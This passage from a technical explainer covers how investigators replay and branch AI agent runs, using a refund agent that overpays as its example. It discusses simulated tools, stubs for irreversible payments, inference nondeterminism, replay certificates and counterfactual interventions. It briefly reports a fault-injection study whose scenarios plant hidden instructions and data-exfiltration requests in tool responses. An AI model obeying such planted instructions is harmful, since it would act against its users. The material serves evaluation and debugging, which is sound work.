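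Less strict tests give higher scores. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) took 1,000 successful simulated runs with 26,716 tool calls and had another language model judge every response. The judge accepted 96.0% of all responses and 88.7% of responses to reads that followed a write. However, a response can be consistent with the history and still differ from what the real tool would have returned. If errors were independent, a 96% acceptance rate at about 27 calls per run would leave only about a third of runs (0.96²⁷) free of errors. Errors probably cluster, so the real share may be higher.

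The main concern with using simulated tools in a replay is that they could change the verdict. *Gecko* (2026) measured how well a language model judged task success from runs with real and simulated tools. With simulated tools, the true positive rate fell from 96.7% to 91.3%, and the true negative rate stayed at 87.5%. A loss of that size is tolerable when failures drop from 18 in 20 to 1 in 20, but the simulator alone could cause a five-point difference between two groups.

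Ordinary code can also imitate a tool, and it tracks the changes its programmer anticipated more dependably than a model does. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 real interactions, half of which ended in an error. A baseline that relied only on the tools' documentation returned generic error messages, while the version that drew on observed behaviour reproduced the server's specific error codes and the structure of its replies. The experimenters rebuilt the correct state before every call, which made the comparison fair but prevented the test from detecting errors that build up over a long run.

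### Sandboxes and live systems

With a copy of the environment from the branch point, the investigator can run the real tools instead of a simulator. The answers are accurate only for what the copy includes, which can be the shop's database but not the bank or the customer's inbox. The copy also needs the current policy in place of the old one, or a second search would return the old one. Each continuation needs a fresh copy, because otherwise changes made in one would affect the next. For example, the second continuation would find an order that the first had already refunded. ZenML's *Complete returns agent tutorial* uses a similar setup for an agent that handles returns, where the refund and replacement tools change only an isolated store in memory.

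If the new run calls the live system, the results reflect whatever has changed since the original run, and the calls have real effects. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves checkpoints of an agent's state. Developers can resume from any checkpoint, with or without changing the saved state, a feature that LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, calls time travel. Steps before the checkpoint do not run again, but everything after it does, including model calls, API requests and pauses for human approval. LangChain warns that resuming does not reverse earlier effects, such as sent messages or database writes, and advises developers to ask for confirmation before a new path that has external effects.

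If the shop resumed its refund run from step 4 in this way, the customer would already have €240. The agent might check the order, see the refund and close the ticket without paying, and the investigator might credit the new policy for that outcome. If the agent didn't check, it could pay another €204. An approval pause before the payment would let somebody stop it.

Some replay tools call live systems by default. Kitaru does so when the developer sets no tool policy, and ZenML warns that replaying a refund this way refunds the card again. Kitaru also reruns the whole agent from the start, so the model regenerates the opening steps and can make a call that isn't in the log as early as step 1. If the connection fails while a replay is being created, retrying the command can start a duplicate, and under the default policy the two replays could issue two more refunds.

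Axia Studio's *Run-Record Utilities* describes a hybrid mode that returns recorded tool outputs where they exist and otherwise runs the tool. This is riskier than it sounds because it runs live only the calls that the original agent never made, and the investigator is least likely to have checked those for safety.

A replay can unintentionally send tool calls to live systems. The September 2026 paper on *NovaFabric* tested its mocked mode, which serves recorded model replies, on ten runs of an agent that decides whether to release software. None of the replays called a live model, but only two finished within 300 seconds. The other eight hung on network steps such as remote logins, because the mode replaced only model replies and sent tool calls to the live environment. The code contained a component for substituting tool results, but nothing started it. The problem was hard to see in the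 replay records, which gave the number of tool calls in the original run as the number served from the log. If the remote machines had responded, the replays could have changed things on them.

The October 2026 report on *NovaFabric* describes a stricter mocked mode. It returns recorded results for tools connected through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools) and, experimentally, for Python tools that the developer has declared. By default, the replay stops with an error if a call has no recorded result or if a recorded result goes unused, which happens when a program skips a step. An optional permissive setting lets the replay continue and records each divergence. For some tools, recording at less than the most detailed level saves only hashes, so the replay has no results to return. The mode reports network connections but does not block them, and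 the developer has not yet repeated the September tests on it. The default is suited to checking that the old run still reproduces, but after a deliberate change to what the agent reads, it would end many of the runs the investigator wants to see.

### Stubs for actions that nobody can undo

Before running a replay, the investigator has to sort the agent's tools by their possible effects. A read-only tool changes nothing. A reversible tool changes only things the investigator can restore, such as the shop's database, while an irreversible tool has effects beyond them.

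| Tools in the refund run | If the replay ran them for real | A safe way to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket, look up the order, search the documents | No change, but the data may be newer than the original run | Run them on the copy from step 4 |
| Write the case note, update the order | Changes to the shop's records, which the shop can restore | Run them on the copy |
| Pay the refund, email the customer | Money and a message leave the shop | Use a stub that also updates the copy |

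A tool's name doesn't always determine its class. A command-line tool can list files or delete them, so the investigator has to judge each command. The September version of *NovaFabric* uses six classes: no effect, read-only, writes that are safe to repeat, writes that are not, effects on outside systems, and unknown. A tool above the permitted class gets a dry-run stub unless the operator explicitly allows it. In the October version, *NovaFabric* runs a tool live only if the operator has set the option for its class, and it treats every MCP call without a recorded result as unknown. This is cautious but sensible, because blocking a harmless lookup wastes one run, while letting a payment through spends real money.

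A tool call that is safe to repeat may not be reversible, and vice versa. Cancelling a coat order twice has the same result as cancelling it once, but the shop may be unable to reinstate the order if someone else has bought the last coat. Adding 50 loyalty points is easy to undo, but doing it twice adds 100.

The stub's reply should look like the real one, with the same fields and an identifier in the usual form. If it mentions a test or a dry run, the agent may conclude that the payment didn't happen and tell the customer so. The reply also has to match the request. Kitaru's static policy returns a fixed result, which works for a simple confirmation, but a fixed receipt for €240 would be wrong if the agent had just paid €204. The stub must also reject whatever the real tool would reject. If it accepts every amount, the investigator will count wrong payments that the real system would have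 blocked.

Later reads have to agree with the stubbed action, so the stub and the lookup need to share one record. In outline:

```
pay_refund(order, amount, key):
    if key is in past_requests:
        return past_requests[key]
    if amount > paid[order] - refunded[order]:
        return the error that the real tool would return
    refunded[order] = refunded[order] + amount
    receipt = new identifier, order, amount, "succeeded"
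    past_requests[key] = receipt
    return receipt

look_up(order):
    return paid[order], refunded[order]
```

If the agent pays €204 and then checks the order, it finds the €204 payment. The same few lines would have prevented the contradiction over the cancelled order.

The `key` in the outline is an idempotency key, a unique label that a program attaches to a request. If the service receives another request with the same label, it returns the first result without acting again. Payment services use these keys so that a program that gets no reply, and can't tell whether the payment went through, can safely retry. The stub must support them too. Otherwise, a program that retries after a timeout would refund the customer twice in the replay, and the investigator would record a failure that the real service would have prevented.

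Idempotency keys do not make it safe to replay a run against a live payment service. If the program creates a new key for each run, as many do, the service treats the replayed payment as a new one and pays again. If the program sends the key from the log, the service may return the old receipt for €240 although the agent asked for €204, or reject the request because the amount has changed. The service may also have deleted the old key, in which case it would pay again.

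Emails are easy to stub when the agent doesn't need a reply. The refund agent closes the ticket after writing to the customer, so a simple confirmation that the email was sent is enough. If the agent had waited for the customer to accept the deduction, the investigator would have to write the customer's reply or have a language model write it, and the outcome of the replay would depend partly on how agreeable that invented customer was.

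## How can one tell whether the rebuilt run matches the original?

An investigator can use a replay to blame the old policy document for the wrong refund only if everything else in the rebuilt run matches the original. Drift is any difference between the two runs that the investigator did not introduce on purpose. To check for drift, the investigator has to choose what to compare, such as the text the tools printed, the rows in the database or the final verdict. Two studies from November 2026 found rebuilt runs that matched on one of these and differed on another.

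### Where drift comes from

Some drift changes what the agent reads, so comparing a tool's output with the log reveals it. For example, a web page may have new text, a stock price may have moved, or a tool that reads the real clock may report today's date. A call that used to work may also return an error because its access token has expired since the original run.

Other drift shows up only at a later step. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, You Liu and Quanchao Lu show this in a small demonstration with a simulated file system. They copied its state once in full and once without the private record of the agent's current folder. Both copies passed the benchmark's own check, but the same command then created a file in the right folder in the full copy and at the top of the file tree in the partial one. Services keep many such records in memory, including which tokens they have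 cancelled and how far a random-number stream has advanced.

The model can change too, because providers update and retire versions. The model provider Cohere warns that internal updates may invalidate a seed, the number that fixes the random draws. Microsoft documents a `system_fingerprint`, a label for the backend configuration that comes with each reply. If the label differs between the refund run and its replay, the two ran on different configurations. Even an unchanged hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt.

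### Why a hosted model varies at temperature 0

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At temperature 0 it always takes the token with the highest probability, but the same prompt still often produces different text. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

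Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the variation between replies to the same prompt to changes in batch size. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and its kernels, the routines that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), split their sums differently for different batch sizes. The number of people using the server therefore affects the rounding in each reply. The paper disputes the common explanation that the variation arises because GPU cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on a GPU gives exactly the same result, and the calculations behind a token don't use the operations that depend on which core finishes first.

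Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens and first differed at the next one, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

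One changed token tends to change the rest, since the model reads its own earlier words. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server, and compared the 512 tokens of each reply. Often hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but after it most replies diverged almost immediately. In an agent, the differences can spread beyond a single reply. If the refund agent searches for "late return rules" where the original run searched for "refund policy", it may get a different document, which changes every later prompt.

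In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. If each call in a forty-call agent run changed that often, and independently, about 64% of repeats would contain at least one changed call. This is only a rough guide, because a model can word a solution differently and still reach the same number. The text therefore probably changes more than 2.5% of the time, but many of those changes would not affect what an agent does.

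Above temperature 0, the random draw that picks each token is a second source of variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the draw, while only repeatable kernels and batch-independent serving control the arithmetic. A seed alone therefore can't guarantee the same tokens. Suppose the draw is 0.6000 and the model picks "refund" whenever the draw is below that word's probability. If rounding moves the probability from 0.6001 to 0.5999, the same seed produces a different word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these probability shifts are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

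### Repeatable inference since 2025

Kernels that always add in the same order are slower. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, a job took 26 seconds on an ordinary server, 55 with the new kernels, and 42 after some tuning. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, added a deterministic mode soon afterwards. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. In one of its tests, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. The deterministic mode also accepts a seed with each request and computes the random part of the choice from it, so runs above temperature 0 repeat too. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

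An investigator needs only the replay's own requests to be repeatable, but SGLang's mode slows every request on the server. Gond and colleagues measured a server handling 11 requests at 931 tokens a second. The speed fell to 415 when one request needed a repeatable answer, because all 11 then went through the slow kernels. Their alternative generates text at full speed, then recomputes that request's recent tokens in batches of a fixed size and goes back to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of the requests finish without going back. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape so that most ordinary kernels can stay in use, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape for one chosen request while the others share batches as usual.

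Repeatability requires more than kernels whose results don't depend on the batch. The server also chooses how to split a long prompt and which earlier results to reuse, and *Vosti* (2026) argues that repeatability has to hold across kernels, scheduler and cache together. Xin and colleagues found that the server also chooses which kernel to use based on the batch. Their system fixes the few values that choice depends on, and seeded runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters then repeated bit for bit under different loads. The system took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another open-source server.

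These methods help only people who control the server. According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide, outputs are "(mostly) deterministic" for developers who keep the seed and all other settings the same, and Microsoft adds that outputs are generally less repeatable when a request allows longer replies. Providers are also removing these controls. In a forum thread titled *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI has deprecated the seed in its Chat Completions interface. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports a temperature setting. Griptape's *anthropic_utils*, part of a library for building agents, treats all later Opus models the same way, along with Sonnet models from 5.0 on, so investigators cannot request temperature 0 from any of these models.

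Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested one hosted model by sending identical requests with the same seed. None of the four replies they could compare was reproduced, whereas a server under their own control reproduced 34 of 34 calls. Four replies is a very small sample, and the intermediary they used may have silently dropped the seed. They also found that 52 of 56 repeated calls no longer had the original prompt, because an earlier reply had changed. A step-by-step comparison of a live agent with its log therefore works for only about one call.

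### Snapshots that match each other but not the live run

Both November studies avoid this problem by leaving the model out, so any difference they find comes from the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp chose 24 points in runs on AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment in which an agent fills hidden slots in a grid by calling tools. The points covered six subject areas, tasks with 5 or 21 hidden slots, and moments one third and two thirds of the way through. From each point, a script that knew the right answers continued the run, trying each slot up to ten times. The experimenters set the tools to fail at random 5% or 20% of the time.

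The experimenters' snapshots had passed every check beforehand. With the random failures switched off, they restored five copies of each of 108 states, and the hashes matched every time. They also planted 45 errors in the copies, and comparing the hashes revealed all 45.

Then they switched the failures on, gave each restored process the same seed as the live run, and let the script continue. The five copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but disagreed with the live run at 9 points when 5% of calls failed and at 20 points when 20% failed.

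The tools draw their failures from the random-number stream whose position the snapshots left out. Suppose a tool fails whenever its number is below 0.2 and the seed produces this stream:

0.71, 0.43, 0.08, 0.55, 0.12, 0.93, 0.62, …

If the live run made four calls before the snapshot, its next call draws 0.12 and fails. A restored copy starts from the beginning of the stream, so its first two calls draw 0.71 and 0.43 and succeed, and its third fails. All five copies do the same because they start from the same wrong point in the stream.

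Comparing copies shows whether restoring a snapshot gives the same result each time, but it cannot expose an error that all the copies share. Here the copies shared an error because the processes were seeded, although seeding looks like good practice. In an earlier trial without seeds, the five copies disagreed with one another at 17 and 22 of the 24 points, which would have alerted anyone who checked.

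| Comparison | Points that differed, 5% of calls failing | Points that differed, 20% failing |
|---|---|---|
| Live run and a second live run with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot with the same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
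| Live run and a restored snapshot that includes the stream's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Repeating the recorded steps worked because it drew the same random numbers as the original run, so the slower method of rebuilding a run was safer in this case. But this method depends on the calls happening in a fixed order, and the benchmark's own program runs tasks in parallel that share one stream of random numbers.

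The final verdict was the same at every point in every comparison because the script kept retrying until it succeeded, so comparing only verdicts would have shown perfect agreement. A live agent might instead give up or hand the case to a colleague if a lookup that succeeded in the original failed at step 6 of the replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this, so their result shows that the replay can differ from the original, but not how often that would change what an agent does.

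In AppWorld, copying the saved database files back did not restore the state, because the program kept using the versions it held in memory. The program raised no error, and only comparing hashes of the restored and saved states revealed the failure. After the databases were reset in memory, all 25 restored copies matched.

### One set of failures, three checks

Liu and Lu studied how the choice of what to compare affects whether a rebuilt run counts as a match. AppWorld's archive holds 147 official runs of an agent built on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and 71 of them failed. Liu and Lu replayed all 71 by executing the archived code in a fresh world, without calling a model. They tested two versions of the replay. One used the declared random seed, and the other also reset the random number generator to that seed before every interaction. They ran each version in two separate processes, for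 284 attempts in total.

A rebuild passed if, in both processes, it matched the archive on every printed output, all 12 files of database changes, and the verdict with its test counts. With the declared seed alone, 42 of the 71 rebuilds passed, and with the resets, 68 did.

| What had to agree | Passed with the declared seed | Passed with resets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed outputs, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 | 26 |
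| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 | 4 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Login tokens account for most of the 26-run gap. AppWorld draws each token's expiry time at random, so a rebuild prints a different token if its random-number stream is in a different position. Mismatched tokens stopped 25 of the 29 runs that failed with the declared seed. When Liu and Lu executed the rest of the archived code in those 25 runs, 24 ended with the right database changes and verdict. The other exceeded its time limit, and they count it as unknown. Runs with at most one login passed every time under both settings. Of the 30 runs with two or more logins, one passed with the declared seed and 27 passed with the resets.

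The other four runs printed the right text and got the right verdict, but their database changes differed. This could have been harmless, for instance if the same changes had been saved in another order, so Liu and Lu sorted and hashed the rows of every table. They found real differences in the phone app's users and text messages, including the codes for resetting passwords. The verdicts did not change because AppWorld's checker tests whether the task was done and ignores most other fields.

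The 26 extra rejections were not necessarily false alarms. The archived code would have done the same thing whatever the tools printed, but a live agent reads the printed text. A different token string will rarely change an agent's plans, but it does change the prompt, which may change the model's choice when two words are almost equally likely. How often this happens is unknown because the experiment did not include a model.

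The timing of the comparison also matters. Exporting the database changes after AppWorld's checker has run lowers the number of passes from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58, because the checker makes the program point to other databases and the export can then save the wrong ones. Liu and Lu kept the original databases and exported from those, which corrected all ten affected runs in the version with resets. Saving a copy before the checker runs avoids the problem.

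### The same call, the same reply and different rows

One failed run in the archive had 65 interactions, 20 logins and 1,365 requests to the apps. It passed every check under both settings, and the two rebuilds had the same table rows, but their random streams were at different positions. Liu and Lu then added one call to each rebuild, a request to send a password reset code to a fixed email address.

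Both rebuilds reported success and printed the same reply, but they left different rows in the table of Spotify users and in the simulated Gmail because the app had drawn a different reset code in each. When Liu and Lu set the random number stream to the same position just before the call, the difference disappeared. Both repetitions gave these results.

No check on the past could have caught this, because only the stream's position differed up to that point. An agent that opened the email and typed in the code would succeed with either one. But replays often feed the agent the logged email. If the restored app has drawn a new code, it will reject the one the agent enters from the log, and the investigator might count this as the agent's failure.

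Login tokens caused a more serious difference in the same run. The original run's logs contain a single token, because repeated logins produced the same one. The rebuild with resets also had a single token, but the rebuild with only the declared seed had 20. Their printed outputs still agreed because the run prints only its first token. Liu and Lu then had each rebuild log out with its current token and use its first token for two more requests, one that reads data and one that writes playlist data. In the rebuild with resets, the logout had cancelled that token, so the app refused both requests. In the other rebuild, the first token was still valid, so the app accepted both requests and added a playlist row to the database. The database files could not show the difference in tokens, because AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens outside the database. A stricter check that compared the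 earlier requests could have rejected the pair, because those requests carried different tokens.

They checked this explanation by forcing the tokens to be the same in both rebuilds, and both then refused. In the one pair that finished, forcing the tokens to be different made both accept. This is a single run from an old version of AppWorld, picked because it was informative. A smaller test on 12 cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, another benchmark of tool use, found no differences. It is therefore unclear how common such hidden differences are.

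### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers publish a replay certificate before they draw conclusions from a replay. The certificate is a measured rate at which runs from the restored state agree with a reference run, when the same fixed procedure carries on in both. With m restored states the rate is

A = (1/m) · Σᵢ 1[φ(restored runᵢ) = φ(reference runᵢ)]

Here φ selects what to compare, such as printed outputs or database rows, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. The researchers have to choose an acceptable rate before measuring the actual one.

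The reference for checking a restored state has to be the live run or a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps, not another restored copy. Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest using a state only if five restored copies have the same hashes and verdicts and a continuation with nothing changed matches the reference. They also suggest planting errors to show that the check can detect them, and counting the restorations that crashed along with those that finished.

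The shop could restore the copy from step 4, run the logged calls from steps 5 to 8, and compare each result and the case note with the log. A useful certificate might then record that 19 of 20 attempted restorations were completed, and that the tool outputs and order rows matched the log exactly in all 19.

Even if 24 independent tries show no difference, the true rate of differences could be as high as 14%, by the usual 95% limit. More importantly, the certificate covers only what the fixed procedure did, and the password reset call came after every check had passed. A continuation with a changed observation will probably take actions that aren't in the log, so the log can't be used to check them. The shop should therefore add some calls the agent might plausibly make, such as looking up a waiver, and compare their results with those from a state rebuilt by repeating the steps.

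The certificate is still needed when there are placebo reruns. Suppose the shop mistakenly restores a database from the day after the refund, so the order already shows the refund. The placebo reruns and the continuations with the current policy both start from this order. Comparing them is fair, but the result applies to an order that has already been refunded, while the shop wanted to know about one that hadn't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also say that starting both groups from one restored state makes the comparison between them valid, but that only a comparison with the live run connects that state to the failure under investigation.

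None of the earlier replay methods they examined reports such a rate. Shah comes closest, with a tool that reports how often replayed actions match the logged ones, but the paper gives no figure.

### Exact agreement or equal frequencies

To test a claim about one run, such as "with the current policy, this run would have paid €204", the replay has to share every random draw with the original, so that only the policy differs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this kind of claim pathwise, and it needs bit-for-bit agreement. For a claim about frequencies, such as "with the current policy, the agent pays the wrong sum less often", the restored state only has to produce each outcome as often as the original state would have.

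Many of the differences above don't affect a claim about frequencies. Random lookup failures are harmless if they happen equally often in the restored state and in the original. A changed reset code is harmless if the agent reads the new one. The cancelled token does matter, because one rebuild accepted the request both times and the other refused it both times, so more reruns would not average out the difference.

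Failing to find a difference between two frequencies doesn't prove that they are equal. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask researchers to set a margin in advance, such as ten percentage points, and to show that the difference lies within it. The original run has only one continuation, so the comparison group has to come from a state rebuilt in some other way, such as by repeating the steps.

Using the same random draws in both runs would make comparisons less noisy, even when the claim is about frequencies. Shah leaves this as a later refinement because it is hard once the runs diverge. If one agent makes an extra lookup, for example, the fifth random number no longer belongs to the same event in both runs. The shop can't share a hosted model's draws anyway, but it can test the environment for exact agreement with a script and then compare how often the live agent fails.

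For the live agent, one also has to choose what counts as the same behaviour. Khatchadourian compares runs by their final decision, by which tools they used, or by the order of the tools, and notes that a fuller record would also allow comparing the inputs and results. Two runs with the same order of tools must have used the same tools, but matching tools don't guarantee matching decisions, or the reverse. On 50 invented data-repair cases, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used its tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case with a negative trade price, all three runs decided to quarantine the record, but only one also called the tool that alerts a human. On three compliance cases, another model called the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions.

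The number of runs also affects these percentages. Khatchadourian calculates that if an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%, and eight runs with probability 43%. The same agent will therefore look more consistent when tested with three runs per case than with eight.

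## What can be changed in the run, and what does each change test?

So far the investigator has made one change to the refund run, replacing last year's policy at step 4 with this year's. Other changes test other explanations of the wrong payment. Causal Agent Replay, the tool Shah describes, offers five. After any of them, the agent makes all its later decisions again.

### Five interventions

| Intervention | In the refund run | What it tests |
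|---|---|---|
| Redraw an action | The agent writes its search at step 4 again from the same prompt | Whether the failure depended on how the agent happened to word the search |
| Force an action | At step 5 the agent checks the date of the policy document | Whether that check would have prevented the wrong payment |
| Replace an observation | The search at step 4 returns this year's policy | Whether the policy the agent read made the difference |
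| Edit the history | The instructions gain a line telling the agent to use only current policies | Whether better instructions would have been enough |
| Swap the model | Another model takes over from step 5 | Whether the failure depends on this particular model |

Redrawing an action changes only the model's random draw. With the invented figures for the shop, a redraw at step 4 would lead to the wrong payment about 30% of the time. A redraw at step 5 would do so 90% of the time, because the old policy is already in the prompt by then. The redraw at step 5 is also the placebo rerun for the policy change.

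Forcing an action can prove very little. If the investigator makes the agent pay €204 at step 9, every continuation will pay the right sum, but this won't explain why the agent chose €240. Shah contrasts redrawing with the method of AgenTracer, another tool for attributing failures, which replaces an action with the correct one. Replacing the action shows where the run could still have been saved, but it doesn't show that this agent would ever have taken the correct action.

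Similarly, a successful model swap doesn't show that the model was the only cause of the failure. Suppose a second model notices the document's date and pays the correct €204 in 15 of 20 continuations. The old policy was still a cause, because the first model paid correctly when given the current one. The failure required both the old document and a model that didn't check its date, and the shop can fix either.

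Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, and Shah checked the results only against two invented causal models with known answers. The list is a sensible way to sort the possible changes, but Shah reports no measurements on real agents.

### Replacing an observation

An observation comes from outside the model, so the investigator can replace it without inventing anything the agent said. If the investigator replaces it at the branch point, the agent has not yet written anything that depends on the old version. Replacing an observation is therefore the cleanest of the five changes when the suspected cause is something a tool returned.

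The investigator can remove an error from a failed run to test whether the failure needed it, or insert one into a successful run to test whether it is enough to cause the failure. If the refund agent stops overpaying once the old policy is removed, the failure in this run needed that policy. If inserting the old policy makes a successful run overpay, the policy is enough to cause the failure in that setting. An error can be enough without being needed, for instance when the customer's ticket also quotes the old rule.

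*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) injects errors into tool responses. It runs an agent on its real tools and records every response, then runs the agent again with one response changed. In the second run, calls that match recorded ones get the recorded results, but once the agent does something new, its calls go to the real tools. The model writes its opening steps again, so the method compares two whole runs rather than continuing from a fixed prefix. Mazumder and Lia ran the agents at temperature 0, and when they repeated 36 scenarios with the same recorded responses, every verdict stayed the same.

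They defined twelve faults and wrote or adapted ten scenarios for each. Four are visible to the agent: a timeout, a server error, a refused permission and a renamed field. Another four return bad data without an error message: a stale value, two conflicting values, an answer to a different question, and an empty result. The last four contain hostile content, such as a hidden instruction or a request to send the user's data elsewhere. To pass, an agent had to notice the problem or at least not act on it.

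Five agent configurations passed between 77 and 105 of the 120 scenarios. Together, they passed 184 of 200 attempts with visible faults and 184 of 200 with hostile content, but only 95 of 200 with silently bad data. In one scenario, the user wants the most recent figure for India's population, and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, with the year, instead of the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. Three configurations reported the old figure as current, while the other two gave the recent one.

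This closely resembles the refund agent's mistake with last year's policy, so the old policy is at least a plausible cause. However, Mazumder and Lia wrote the scenarios with silently bad data themselves and ask readers to treat that finding as a hypothesis. Their pass rates also measure how often agents mishandle stale data in general, while the shop wants to know whether stale data explains one particular payment.

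### Rewriting the history

An investigator can also change text from earlier in the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp divide such changes into four kinds. Suppose the investigator branches just before the payment at step 9, when the prompt contains last year's policy, the calculation of €240 and the agent's note about it.

A repaired history corrects these errors in place to test whether they caused the payment. A change of source keeps the wording but attributes the calculation to another source, such as a colleague, to test whether the agent relied on it because it was the agent's own. Replacing steps 5 to 8 with inert text that has the same number of tokens and turns tests whether the agent failed because the prompt had grown long. An inserted error is a mistake added to a history that had none.

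The length control is needed because a repaired history is often shorter or tidier than the original, and an agent may do better for that reason alone. If the errors turn out to matter, the shop should correct the history, and if the source matters, it should label the text differently. If only length matters, neither change will help. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed an experiment with eight versions of the same history to separate these effects, but they have not run it.

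Compaction is a kind of rewriting that long-running agents undergo routinely. When the prompt grows too long, the program replaces the older part with a summary and leaves the environment unchanged. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied 590 compactions in AppWorld runs. For each one, they rebuilt the environment and let the same model continue from two prompts, one with the recent steps in full and one with the new summary in their place. They ran three to five continuations per prompt, 4,640 in all, and stopped each after at most five actions.

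The continuations from the summary had about 11 more blocked actions per 100 at the first step. From the second step on, they also repeated more of the agent's earlier calls. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reran the analysis on the published data and found a combined excess of 0.51 blocked or repeated actions per continuation after five actions. The hash in this AppWorld experiment covered only the recipe for rebuilding a run, so the two continuations may not have started from exactly the same state.

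Min and colleagues also used a simpler test that needs no environment. They sampled only the agent's next action, 24 times per prompt, without carrying it out. Then they measured how far the choices moved from those the agent made with its full history, on a scale where 0 means the same choices and 1 means no overlap. The distance was 0.149 with an older summary and the recent steps in full, 0.233 when the recent steps were folded into a new summary, and 0.289 when they were missing altogether. The new summary had therefore kept some of the recent steps' influence. This kind of test doesn't show whether a different action would do any harm.

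Five actions are also too few to show whether a summary makes the whole task fail. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* by running nine continuations per prompt to the end of the task at 197 compactions. Of these, 151 made the rest of the run longer, but only 12 added more than five steps, and only 11 lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. Even in runs that failed, 43 of the 67 compactions left the success rate unchanged, 20 lowered it and four raised it. With nine continuations, one extra failure changes the rate by 11 points, so some of the small drops must be chance, but chance alone would have produced about as many rises as drops.

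In this follow-up, the agent continued without any further compaction from both prompts. Because of that choice, the effects of single compactions add up:

success without compaction − success with compaction = E[H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₖ]

Here Hᵢ is the drop in success caused by the i-th compaction in a run, and E is the average over runs. The drops can be summed because the agent behaves normally between compactions, so its average chance of success doesn't change there. If later compactions had stayed on, each Hᵢ would have included part of the damage done by later ones.

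### The same words from another source

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether the apparent source of a text matters. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, among a model's own earlier thoughts and asked the model to check its reasoning. In other versions, they repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's response or an entry in the system's memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task type, with 30 tasks in each. They kept only tasks in which the model had failed to correct the claim without being asked.

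In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside label significantly increased how often the model named the claim as wrong. The best label raised that rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. The memory entry worked best on most arithmetic tasks, and a plain user message worked best on most logic puzzles.

This experiment changes two things, because the second copy also shows the model which claim to look at. Chen and colleagues measured this effect in Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic tasks. The model named the error in 16.7% of tasks when the error appeared only in its thoughts, in 40% when a neutral tag set a second copy apart, and in 70% when the second copy was a memory entry. So roughly 30 of the 53 percentage points came from the memory label and the rest from setting the claim apart.

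The label had a large effect on how often the models explicitly corrected the error but little effect on their final answers, because the models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. The size of the measured effect therefore depends on which outcome the experimenter counts. For the refund run, the outcome that matters is the sum paid.

An investigator who replaces an observation should keep its source the same. The agent got last year's policy from a search result, so this year's policy should also come from a search result. A user message saying "late returns now lose 15%" would test a new rule and a new source at once.

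### Changing the message and changing the world

Rewriting the history changes what the agent has read but leaves the files and databases as they were. By step 9, the refund agent has written a note of €240 into the case file. If the investigator rewrote the history so that the agent had read this year's policy, calculated €204 and noted that amount, the case file in the shop's database would still contain €240.

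Suppose the agent opens the case file once more before it pays. Here are some invented results for the four possible combinations, with 20 continuations each:

| Wrong payments, of 20 | Case file says €240 | Case file says €204 |
|---|---|---|
| History says €240 | 18 | 15 |
| History says €204 | 10 | 1 |

If h is the original history, s the original environment state, and h′ and s′ the corrected ones, the effect of the message alone is

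P(failure | h, s) − P(failure | h′, s) = 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40

and the effect of correcting both is

P(failure | h, s) − P(failure | h′, s′) = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85

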